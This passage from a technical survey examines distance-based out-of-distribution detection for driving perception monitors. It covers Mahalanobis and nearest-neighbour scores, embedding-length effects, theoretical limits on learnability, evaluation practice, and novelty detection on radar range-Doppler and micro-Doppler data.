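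Müller and Hein traced the difference to the Gaussian assumption. In a Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, embeddings from one class should all have nearly the same length. The lengths of real SwinV2-B embeddings varied much more, both within and between classes, than those of artificial embeddings drawn from the fitted Gaussians. The real features also had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Müller and Hein then measured how much each class's variance differed from the shared variance. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance was typically off by about half. For the augreg network it was 0.05, or about a fifth. Sun and colleagues had also formally tested their own network's features and rejected the hypothesis that each class was Gaussian.

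In SwinV2-B, long embeddings got high novelty scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was familiar. To test this, Müller and Hein rescaled the embeddings of the NINCO images without changing their directions. The monitor flagged every NINCO image when they doubled the lengths and missed every one when they halved them. It also accepted an embedding of all zeros.

An all-zero embedding can look normal for the same reason as the centre of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of training embeddings from their own class means always equals the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. If a class mean is half a standard deviation from zero along each principal direction, the squared distance from zero to that mean is 1,024 × 0.25, or 256, so zero is much closer to the class mean than an ordinary image is. Plain black images, such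 as those from a covered lens, contain little variation and produce weak activations, so their embeddings are often short and they can get past this monitor too.

Müller and Hein's remedy, also called Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. This lowered the FPR95, averaged over five test sets, for 41 of the 44 networks, and the overall mean fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO, SwinV2-B improved from 58.2% to 31.3%, but the augreg network, whose embedding lengths already varied little, got worse, from 31.3% to 35.7%. The table compares scores by their FPR95 on NINCO, in per cent.

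| Score | SwinV2-B | ViT-B (augreg) | Mean of 44 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 58.2 | 31.3 | 53.8 |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 31.3 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.4 | 37.1 | 43.2 |
| k-th nearest neighbour, unit length | 57.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Gaussian mixture, unit length | 56.3 | 50.1 | 61.0 |

For a given network, the best and worst scores differ by roughly a factor of two. The choice of score also determines which network looks better. SwinV2-B is far behind with plain Mahalanobis distance but ahead once the embeddings are scaled to unit length.

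Across the 44 networks, relative Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 than plain Mahalanobis distance on the two test sets most similar to ImageNet (58.8% against 62.5%) and a slightly higher one on the other three (about 30% against 29%). These results fit the formula for the relative distance, which subtracts what all classes have in common. The subtraction can help detect an unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph, but it can also remove evidence that the whole image is strange.

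Unit-length scaling also spread false alarms across more classes. At the FPR95 threshold, the ordinary images that SwinV2-B wrongly rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after it.

Scaling doesn't reliably fix the problem with blank images. Müller and Hein tried 17 kinds of artificial image, such as noise and single colours, and counted a failure when a monitor missed at least 10% of the images of one kind. With plain Mahalanobis distance, 4 of the 39 networks tested had no failures. After scaling, 19 had none, but two still failed on 15 of the 17 kinds.

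Nearest-neighbour scores can depend even more on length. Sun and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained by a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together. Scaling the embeddings to unit length reduced the average FPR95 from about 99.5% to 38.5%. Before scaling, familiar images had longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long embeddings can be far apart even when their directions are fairly similar. For example, suppose a stored embedding has length 10. A new embedding of the same length at an angle of 60 degrees is 10 away from it, while one half as long at the same angle is only 8.7 away and so looks more familiar.

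Sun and colleagues also found that nearest neighbours beat Mahalanobis distance on average, the reverse of Müller and Hein's result. With the same features from one network trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis distance, but which score did better depended on the test set. Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of the house numbers in SVHN, against 28% for nearest neighbours. For scene photographs, it missed 68% of LSUN, against 19% for nearest neighbours, and 6% of iSUN, against 25%.

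### When length carries information

In the ball example, scaling to unit length moves the dark road to (1, 0), the same point as a typical training frame, so no score computed from the scaled embeddings can flag it.

Some training methods make an embedding's length a measure of familiarity. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn by increasing the cosine similarity between altered copies of an image. Each training step moves an embedding at right angles to its direction, which always lengthens it. A step of length 1 from an embedding of length 5 gives a length of √26, or about 5.1. Common kinds of image get more of these steps and end up with longer embeddings. In two such networks trained on CIFAR-10, unseen CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter embeddings than the training images, and CIFAR-100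 images had much shorter ones. Cosine distance misses this signal because it ignores length, even though the networks were trained using cosine similarity.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images also tend to have short embeddings in ordinary classifiers. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) used embedding length alone as the novelty score for a network trained without labels. The AUROC was 0.99 for heavily corrupted images and between 0.80 and 0.95 for galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. The score did not detect mild blur or contrast changes, which the network had learned to ignore.

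But unfamiliar images don't always have shorter embeddings. In many of Müller and Hein's networks, the NINCO images had longer embeddings than the ImageNet images, while artificial noise had shorter ones. An engineer using length therefore has to check whether unfamiliar inputs make embeddings longer or shorter, or flag unusual lengths in both directions. Scoring length and direction separately would catch both the ball and the dark road, but false alarms from both tests would count toward the same limit.

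Janiak and colleagues vary how strongly the feature vector's length is normalized. They replace z with z/|z|^β, which keeps the direction and changes the length from |z| to |z|^(1−β). Setting β = 0 keeps the original length, and β = 1 gives unit length. With β = 0.5, lengths of 100 and 60 become 10 and 7.7, so the difference shrinks. The best β varied widely between networks and test sets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Over 12 vision transformers, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with the original lengths and 36.0% with unit length, a much smaller gain than Müller and Hein's. For one large transformer, unit length raised the FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%.

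### Outliers in the store

Stored training embeddings can be outliers because of a faulty frame, a wrong label or a rare scene. With k = 1, a single outlier makes every frame near it look familiar, while with k = 50 it would take 50 outliers near a frame to do the same. Mahalanobis distance uses a covariance matrix instead of individual neighbours, and outliers inflate that matrix. If one training frame in a hundred had an object value of 10, the standard deviation of that feature would rise from 1 to about 1.4, and the ball's score would fall from 4 to about 2.8.

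Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that extreme stored embeddings were further from ordinary images than from some unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what a distance score needs. Their remedy limits every feature of the stored embeddings to the range

μ_j − d_j to μ_j + d_j,

where μ_j is the feature's mean and d_j is a chosen percentile of its distances from that mean. Any stored value outside the range moves to the nearest limit, while new frames keep their original values. With an ImageNet network, this lowered the nearest-neighbour FPR95 by 5.65 percentage points, from 30.4%, on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. It helped a score based on Gaussians much less. A percentile that is too high leaves extreme values in place, and one that is too low removes useful information.

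Clipping can also erase rare conditions that engineers collected on purpose. With the 95th percentile, the brightness range in the example would be 80.4 to 119.6. A stored frame from a dark tunnel at (60, 0) would move to (80.4, 0), and an identical frame on the next drive would be about 20 units from it instead of zero.

### Neighbours, store size and regularisation

The best k depends on the size of the store, n, because the density estimate behind the score depends on k/n. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the best k was 1,000 with the full training set and 10 with a random 1% of it. The average FPR95 was almost the same, at 38.5% with the full set and 39.2% with the 1% sample, and the smaller store cut the time per image from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds.

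An average can hide what happens to rare scenes. A traffic sign that appears in three of a hundred thousand training images gets a low score only if k is 3 or less, because its fourth neighbour must be a different scene. A random 1% sample of the training images omits all three 97% of the time, and the sign then gets a high score whatever k is. Driving data can also make a scene look more common than it is. A car that waits at a red light for a minute and records ten frames a second adds 600 nearly identical frames to the store. Even with k = 50, all the neighbours of a similar frame come from that one stop.

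Mahalanobis distance also has a setting: engineers often add a small number ε to every variance so that the covariance matrix has a stable inverse. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) nevertheless describes the unit-length version as free of hyperparameters. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses ε = 0.00001 with unit-length embeddings. Even this small value can matter, because the variances of such embeddings add up to at most 1, so with 1,024 features they average less than 0.001. With this ε, a direction with a variance of 0.000001 loses about 91% of its weight.

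Those weak directions can matter. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score using only some of the principal directions, and for one vision transformer, the score detected unfamiliar images best when it relied mainly on the directions with the least variance. In the example with the ball, adding ε = 3 to both variances lowers the ball's score from 4 to 2, while the threshold falls only from 3.03 to about 2.6. The monitor then misses the ball but still flags the dark road, which scores 3.9. As ε grows further, the ranking of frames approaches that of plain Euclidean distance.

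## Can the right features and distance be chosen before the unusual situations are known?

Each choice in a monitor, from the encoder to the small ε in the covariance matrix, helps with some unusual frames and hurts with others. Engineers could test the options if they had those frames, but a monitor is mostly needed for frames that nobody has collected yet. A neutral measure, which gives every property equal weight, doesn't solve this problem because it makes all pairs of frames equally similar.

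### Why similarity needs weights

Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it makes a duckling and a swan as similar as two swans. Suppose there are n possible frames, and let a property be any set of frames, namely those that have it. Two frames share a property if both belong to the set. Each of the other n − 2 frames can be in the set or out of it, so the number of properties that the two frames share is

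2^(n−2),

whichever two frames they are.

Suppose there are four frames, showing the stored empty road, the same road shifted by three pixels, the road with a child on it, and the road in fog. They have 16 properties in this sense, and every pair shares exactly 4 and differs on 8. By this count, the empty road is as similar to the road with the child as it is to the shifted road. The theorem applies to digital cameras because the number of possible frames is enormous but finite.

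Most of these properties are artificial, such as "is either the shifted road or the foggy one", so an obvious objection is that they shouldn't count. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* considers several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion and argues for weighting properties by how natural or important they are. If "has a person on the road" counts ten times and everything else once, the road with the child differs from each of the other frames by 17, while those differ from one another by 8. If "is in fog" gets the extra weight instead, the foggy road becomes the most unusual frame. The theorem doesn't determine which weighting to prefer. Le Lan and Dinh's recodings raise roughly the same problem for density.

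Simplicity is one candidate for a neutral weight. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) gives each property a weight of e^(−β·length), where length is the length of a computer program that generates the set of things with that property. When β is close to zero, all programs count almost equally and the ugly duckling theorem applies again. When β is large, only the shortest programs matter, and the distance from x to y becomes the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Drawing a child on a road takes a longer program than darkening the road, so the child would look more unusual, as a driver would want. But moving every leaf on a roadside tree to where the wind has blown it would take an even longer program, so a windy day would look more unusual than the child.

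Training data alone don't supply the weights either. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) relates the ugly duckling theorem to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations can't favour one description over the other.

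### What ordinary frames can teach

An algorithm might still learn a good rule from ordinary frames if the unusual ones obeyed some restriction. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out which restrictions are enough. In their setting an algorithm receives n ordinary frames and returns a rule for accepting or rejecting new ones. The test data then contain a share α of unusual frames, and for a monitor that only accepts or rejects, the rule's risk is

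R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out,

where R_in is its error rate on ordinary frames and R_out its error rate on unusual ones. Detection is learnable for a family of situations if one algorithm gets as close as we like to the lowest risk available, in every situation in the family, as n grows.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make this choice in advance if the family contains every possible situation, because ordinary and unusual frames can overlap. Suppose pedestrians close to the kerb make up 10% of ordinary frames and 30% of unusual ones, and everything else is easy to separate. If α is the share of all frames that are unusual, accepting the kerb frames gives a risk of 0.3α, and rejecting them gives a risk of 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better if α is below 0.25, and rejecting is better if it is above. An algorithm trained only on ordinary frames has no information about α or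 the 30%, so it can't determine which option is better.

Detection can be unlearnable even when no frame belongs to both sources. Fang and colleagues show this for cases with infinitely many possible inputs and rules of limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension, which ordinary neural networks have). Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the result and disprove one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. They show that non-overlapping sources don't guarantee learnability even when every conceivable rule is available and the number of training frames has no fixed limit. This is because any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many situations. For example, if the training frames have brightnesses of 40 and 50, a frame at 45 may be ordinary or unusual.

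Detection is learnable under some restrictions. One is that the set of possible inputs is finite and the family of rules includes nearly every possible rule. The set of possible digital frames is finite, but one rule that meets the learnability requirement is to accept exactly the frames already seen, which is useless when there are 256^307,200 possible frames. Another restriction is that the ordinary data come from one of finitely many sources and that, for each source, a single rule is nearly optimal against all the unusual data that could accompany it.

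For a distance-based monitor, the most relevant restriction is that every unusual frame lies more than some distance τ from every ordinary one. Fang and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbour detection then works, given enough data from a bounded space. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this gap alone makes detection learnable. If the ordinary data also have a limited spread, the number of frames needed has a bound known in advance. A smooth-density assumption can replace the gap, provided the ordinary and unusual sources still don't overlap.

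The bound may have little practical use. A nearest-neighbour rule accepts every ordinary frame only if each one is within τ of a stored frame. If ordinary frames spread over ten times τ in each of 20 independent directions, this requires more than 10^20 stored frames.

More importantly, the size of the gap depends on the distance function. In raw pixels, τ would have to be smaller than the distance between the frame with the child and the stored frame of the empty road. A slight turn of the camera moves an ordinary frame further than that, so the store would need separate frames for every such turn. Good features could make the gap wide compared with ordinary variation, but the engineer would have to choose them before applying the theorem, so the theorem can't be used to derive that choice.

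Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so the problem isn't limited to one evaluation metric. They conclude that different scenarios need different algorithms. These are worst-case theorems, though, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful structure, or because the cases that arise are average ones.

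### An oracle with both kinds of data

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much worse detection is when networks are trained without knowledge of the unusual data. In their simplest example, they trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with about 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

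In a larger test, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: the plants and animals of iNaturalist, a collection of textures, and ImageNet-OOD, which shows objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each combination of network and image set, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learned from the features of both ordinary and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real monitor never has. On the harder sets, the oracle still made mistakes on new images. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 an irreducible error due to indistinguishable features.

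Calling the shortfall "irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If unfamiliar images surrounded the ordinary ones on all sides, the oracle could do no better than guess, while distance from the mean would separate them easily. The shortfall is better treated as an estimate of the information lost in the features.

A second source of error is features that vary but have nothing to do with the anomaly. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the ordinary and unfamiliar images together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only those. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which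 is designed to discount irrelevant variation using ordinary data only, improved results for these networks little or not at all.

The relevant directions differed between sets. With one of the transformers, using the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it significantly worse on textures and iNaturalist. The anomaly that shifts one coordinate out of 1,000 is an extreme case, because a monitor that uses only that coordinate misses anomalies in the other 999.

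*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that, in a simplified Gaussian setting, the difference between a detector's hit rate and its false-alarm rate falls as 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes it uses. The best representation is therefore the smallest one that includes the anomalous attribute, but nobody has specified which attribute that is. Even a foundation model that could produce any features on request wouldn't help, because the engineer wouldn't know which ones to request. *No Free Lunch* (2023) concludes that a detector has to rely on some prior assumption about the anomalies.

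Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in documents, text and images. Over 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the new class reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ordinary data closed the gap. The gap was smaller for office memos (0.985 with labels, 0.937 without) than for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware (0.882 with labels, 0.51 to 0.60 without).

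### A better fit can mean worse detection

If an engineer has no unusual frames, choosing the distance function that best describes the ordinary ones can also fail. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to one network's ImageNet features, as Mahalanobis distance does, and then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity, which ignores all differences in variance. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved at every step.

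They explain the conflict with a one-dimensional example. Ordinary and unusual data follow Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 2 respectively. The model that fits the ordinary data perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model whose mean is wrongly placed far on the negative side flags the highest values, and its AUROC is 0.92. But if the unusual data had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 0.08, while the right model's would stay at 0.86. The accurate model detects anomalies in both directions, but in each direction it does somewhat worse than a model that is wrong in a way that favors that direction. Which model is preferable depends on how much the engineer knows about the direction of the anomalies.

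Scores that use a classifier's uncertainty instead of a distance have the same problem. An ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows several objects leaves the classifier unsure which label to give. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also gave confident labels to pictures of stripes, which belong to no ImageNet class.

### Larger models and practice outliers

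Larger networks trained on more data reduce these errors. The FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD, using the classifier's largest output as the score, was 80% for a standard ResNet-50 and 45% for the largest version of DINOv2. Li and colleagues stress that even for that DINOv2 model, the oracle's shortfall was over 5%, and the best practical score performed well below the oracle.

AUROC also jumped for networks whose earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, although their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Large models may therefore appear better at detecting novelty in general partly because their training included the kinds of images that count as novel in the test.

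Another approach, outlier exposure, also trains the network on images from a separate outlier collection. An extra term in the training objective rewards the network for spreading its confidence evenly over all classes on these images. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most of their sets with new kinds of object, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look nothing like photographs. It also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, because the network had learned to spread its confidence on a wide range of images. A carmaker could avoid this loss of accuracy by training a separate network for the monitor, but the monitor would still depend on the outliers used in training.

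How well a network detects unusual inputs depends on the outliers used to train it, most clearly when those outliers form a class of their own. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. A road monitor trained with planks and tyres as its outliers would probably catch other debris but not a deer.

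### How far the two sides disagree

Broad pretrained features nevertheless do well on many shifts they weren't tuned for. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used DINOv2's features unchanged, with standard scores such as nearest-neighbour distance, and matched a more complex method that needs tuning on the ordinary data. Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet made the results worse on three of four test sets, perhaps because the network lost distinctions that aren't needed to tell the ImageNet classes apart. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* makes a similar case for both images and text, using frozen models with up to four billion parameters.

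In factory inspection, *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) detected defects with pretrained encoders and one example image. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect detector, was 97.9 with DINOv3, 97.4 with DINOv2 and 87.9 with CLIP.

These successes are compatible with the impossibility results, because the theorems only rule out an algorithm that works in every situation and the experiments cover particular situations. An oracle with an AUROC just under 0.95 supports Li and colleagues' claim that scale leaves an error of over 5%, but most engineers would still welcome a monitor that good. Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pretraining.

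A monitor also does not have to detect every novelty, such as a new model of car or an unfamiliar shopfront. Restricting the task to changes that affect driving reduces the set of situations in which the algorithm has to succeed, and Fang and colleagues' positive results depend on restrictions of this sort.

In Watanabe's terms, pretraining provides a set of weights. They reflect the images and objective used in training, and may suit one application better than another. CLIP did much worse than DINOv2 on factory parts, but in Keser and colleagues' tests it did much better than DINOv2 on road obstacles and in fog. A pretrained encoder is therefore a good starting point, but its results elsewhere are weak evidence of how well it will do on a given road.

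The disagreement is about whether anyone can say in advance which novelties matter. Li and colleagues mention driving as a case where the unusual inputs are different each time. They do look different, but many hazards share a property, such as being solid and in the car's path. An engineer can collect examples of that property before seeing the next hazard, but not examples of a hazard that resembles none of the known ones, and no choice of distance function will make up for those missing examples.

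### Choosing with two lists

Li and colleagues observe that the user decides what counts as OOD. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, with dogs and cats equally common overall. A model of how often each breed occurs scores any given dog as about 100 times more unusual than any given cat. This is correct if the purpose is to detect rare breeds, but a mistake if the purpose is to detect other animals, in which case the model should record only "dog" and "cat".

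A designer therefore has to write down the monitor's purpose by listing which changes must raise an alarm, such as an object in the lane or a covered lens, and which must not, such as a slight turn of the camera, or darkness if the car drives well at night. Each change needs actual frames for testing the monitor, preferably of the same scene with and without the change, so that the monitor can't pass by reacting to a different street.

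The designer then tests each candidate combination of features and distance function on both lists. For example, with the two features used earlier, brightness and the presence of a small object, the ball has values (100, 4) and the dark road has (60, 0). A covered lens might give (5, 0).

| Rule | Ball: must alarm | Covered lens: must alarm | Dark road: must not alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the mean | missed | alarm | false alarm |
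| Cosine distance | alarm | missed | no alarm |
| Mahalanobis distance | alarm | alarm | false alarm |
| Cosine distance, or brightness below 30 | alarm | alarm | no alarm |

None of the three standard distances gets every entry on the list right. Cosine distance looked like the right choice until the covered lens was added, and an average over the entries would have hidden this failure. A separate limit on brightness fixes it and flags almost no ordinary frames, because their brightness almost never falls below 30. Cosine and Mahalanobis distance each get two of the three entries right, but their mistakes have quite different consequences.

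When a candidate misses a required alarm, an oracle like Li and colleagues' can help find the cause. The designer trains a classifier on the features of frames with and without the hazard, then tests it on new scenes. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, the features have probably lost the information about the hazard, and the designer needs another encoder. If it can, the features contain that information and the distance function is causing the miss.

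Features and a distance that work on the listed shifts may still fail on others, so the designer should hold out whole families of shift. Tuning on light fog and testing on heavy fog gives little evidence of how the monitor would handle dirt on the lens. A better test is to choose the monitor using every family but one, test it on the family left out, and repeat this for each family. The results estimate how well the selection method handles a kind of shift it wasn't designed for, but only for kinds that somebody thought to include.

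The held-out family must also be absent from the training frames and the store. Balachandran describes a document benchmark that treated memos as the unfamiliar class, although the network had trained on them and the detector's reference data contained them. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, and it rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos from both and retrained the network. The warning sign was that a classifier with labels could identify the memos perfectly while every detector without labels did badly. In controlled tests, this sign appeared in 18 of 20 contaminated cases and one of 32 clean ones. With a pretrained encoder, the designer usually can't remove a family from the original training data, so the test may be too easy.

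Finally, a designer can combine scores that miss different kinds of anomaly. As with coordinates and image patches, adding the scores works better when an anomaly raises several of them a little, and giving each score its own threshold works better when an anomaly raises one a lot. Suppose ten independent scores each follow a standard Gaussian on ordinary frames, and the total false-alarm rate is set to 1%. If an anomaly raises one score by 4, the sum detects it 14% of the time, and separate thresholds detect it 82% of the time.

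Li and colleagues tested a simple sum of Mahalanobis distance and classifier confidence. The sum helped some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores came from the same network, so both fail when a dog's features coincide with a cat's. At least one of the combined scores should come from an encoder trained differently.

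## How is distance defined for radar and lidar data?

A dark or foggy camera image may show no sign of an obstacle that radar or lidar easily detects, so a novelty score based on radar or lidar data can catch some of what a camera monitor misses. But radar data go through several processing steps before anyone compares two frames, and lidar data are often unordered lists of points, both of which affect what a distance can mean.

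### From echoes to maps

A common type of radar sends short signals called chirps, whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes each echo with the signal it is currently sending. The difference in frequency between the two increases with the object's distance. *MCROOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) used a small indoor radar that sends 64 chirps per frame, 20 frames a second. It takes 128 samples of each chirp on three antennas, so each raw frame contains 24,576 numbers.

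A Fourier transform over the samples within each chirp separates the echoes by distance, in cells of 15 centimetres. The software merges the signals from the three antennas into one channel, which discards the direction of each echo, and subtracts the echoes from everything that stands still. A Fourier transform across the 64 chirps then separates the remaining echoes by speed, in cells of about 0.1 metres per second. The result is a range-Doppler map, an image of 64 by 64 cells that shows the echo's strength at each distance and speed. Because the maps leave out stationary objects, a monitor that receives only these maps can't flag a new piece of furniture.

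Arms, legs and rotor blades move at their own changing speeds, which spreads an object's echo over many speed cells. Stacking the speed readings from successive bursts at one range (distance from the radar) gives a micro-Doppler signature, an image of speed against time. It shows the rhythm of the movement but not where the object is. Car radars usually keep only the cells that stand out from their surroundings and report each as a point with a range, direction, speed and strength. Echoes below the detection limit are left off this list, so they cannot affect the distance computed between two lists.

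### Linear power or decibels

Engineers often convert echo power to decibels, a logarithmic scale on which ten times the power is 10 decibels more. Like gamma encoding in a camera, this changes which readings have a low density. If a cell contains only receiver noise, or echoes from many small reflectors, its power P follows an exponential distribution with mean μ:

p(P) = (1/μ) · e^(−P/μ).

This density is highest at P = 0. For the power in decibels, y = 10 · log₁₀ P, the change-of-variables formula multiplies the density by dP/dy, which is proportional to P. The density of y is therefore proportional to

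P · e^(−P/μ),

which is highest at P = μ. The most probable reading is zero on the linear scale and the mean power on the decibel scale.

Suppose a monitor flags the 5% of readings with the lowest density. On the linear scale, these are all strong echoes, more than 3.0 times the mean. On the decibel scale, they are readings below 0.04 or above 4.8 times the mean, and about five in six are weak readings. If ice on the antenna blocked nearly all the power, the linear monitor would score the weak readings as normal, while the decibel monitor would flag them.

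The scale also matters when a monitor compares whole maps by squared Euclidean distance. Suppose a stored map and a new one each have 4,096 cells of exponential noise with the same mean. The table shows how far two changes to the new map move the distance on average, in standard deviations of its ordinary variation. In the first, an object raises the mean power of ten cells a hundredfold. In the second, a blocked sector reduces the mean power of 500 cells to a tenth.

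| Change | Linear power | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Strong object in 10 cells | +690 | +0.6 |
| Blocked sector of 500 cells | −0.3 | +7 |

On the linear scale, a few strong cells contribute more to the distance than all the others combined. Nearby objects also count for more, because echo power falls with the fourth power of range, so a pedestrian at 40 metres returns a sixteenth of the power returned at 20. The blocked sector makes the map look slightly more familiar because its cells fluctuate less. In decibels, a noise cell has a standard deviation of 5.6 dB whatever its mean, so the combined noise from thousands of empty cells hides the object's contribution to the distance.

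### People, fans and breathing

Kahya and colleagues trained MCROOD, an autoencoder with one encoder and three decoders, on maps of people sitting, standing and walking. Each decoder reconstructs one activity, and MCROOD flags a frame as unusual if all three reconstruction errors exceed their thresholds. They recorded four people in 16 rooms, trained on ten of the rooms and tested on the other six. They counted any other moving thing in a room as unusual, including a table fan, a toy car, a robot vacuum cleaner, and swinging curtains and laundry.

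Separate test rooms are important because networks trained on such data tend to learn the room itself, as the same researchers note in *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (2023). A simpler detector in that paper scored each map from the encoder's output, without reconstructing the map, and separated a walking person from moving objects with an AUROC of 0.91.

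Sitting people are harder to detect. A chest that rises 5 millimetres in two seconds moves at 2.5 millimetres per second, a fortieth of one speed cell, so its echo is grouped with those of still objects, which the software mostly removes. MCROOD therefore takes as input the sum of 50 consecutive maps, covering 2.5 seconds.

Summing changes the distances between maps. If breathing makes a cell brighter by a in every frame, and the cell's noise varies independently with standard deviation σ, the sum of N maps is brighter by N · a and its noise has a standard deviation of √N · σ. In a squared distance, breathing's contribution grows by a factor of N² and the noise's by N, so with N = 50 breathing counts 50 times as much relative to the noise. If breathing brightened 20 of the 4,096 cells by 0.5σ, it would raise the squared distance by 0.03 of that distance's standard deviation in single maps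 and by 1.4 standard deviations in the sums. But the sum discards the order of the frames and takes time to respond, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 35 metres in 2.5 seconds.

The table gives the AUROC for MCROOD and for Mahalanobis distance on the features of a ResNet-50 network.

| Score | Input | Sitting | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCROOD | Single maps | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
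| MCROOD | Sum of 50 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis | Single maps | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis | Sum of 50 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

For sitting people, the choice of score hardly mattered, but summing maps raised the AUROC of both scores by more than 0.8. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of summing because Kahya and colleagues tested single maps on detectors trained on sums. Single maps were all fainter than those sums, and a sitting person's was probably the faintest. A detector trained on single maps might do better. MCROOD also still missed 51% of the objects at the threshold that accepted 95% of standing people.

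MCROOD tended to flag scenes with a person next to a running fan because the fan's echo dominated. The same researchers' follow-up, *HOOD* (2023), counts a person with a fan as ordinary and only a fan without a person as unusual. HOOD sums 200 maps, covering ten seconds, and adds a second kind of map that shows slower movements. In 14 rooms absent from training, its AUROC was 0.96 for standing people and 0.93 for people sitting or lying down. Without the summing, these fell to 0.85 and 0.76, a much smaller loss than MCROOD's.

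The features mattered here too. On HOOD's data for standing people, Kahya and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.38 with ResNet-34, 0.82 with ResNet-50 and 0.71 with ResNet-101.

### Counting rotor blades

An air-surveillance radar's rotating antenna points at each target only briefly, so the radar can't measure speeds finely. In *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures*, Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2022) simulated such a radar observing small helicopters with one, two, four or six blades. Each signature had 64 bursts of 64 speed cells, and people without expertise could easily tell the four types apart by eye. Bauw and colleagues trained detectors on one type and treated the others as unusual.

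They first converted the power to a logarithmic scale, then compared two representations. One was the signature itself, with all but the most active speed cells set to zero. The other was a covariance matrix, which records how the speed cells vary together over the 64 bursts and discards the order of the bursts. They also reduced the covariance matrices to fewer numbers, using both ordinary principal component analysis and a version adapted to the curved space that such matrices form. Distance in that space depends on ratios. For a single variance, the distance between a and b is |log a − log b|, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 100 to 200, as it does in decibels.

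Local outlier factor, a score that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, had an AUROC of 0.57 on the signatures. On the covariance matrices, its AUROC rose to 0.66 with ordinary analysis and 0.78 with the adapted version. But the adapted version lowered the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.34 for a score based on random projections, which approximates Mahalanobis distance.

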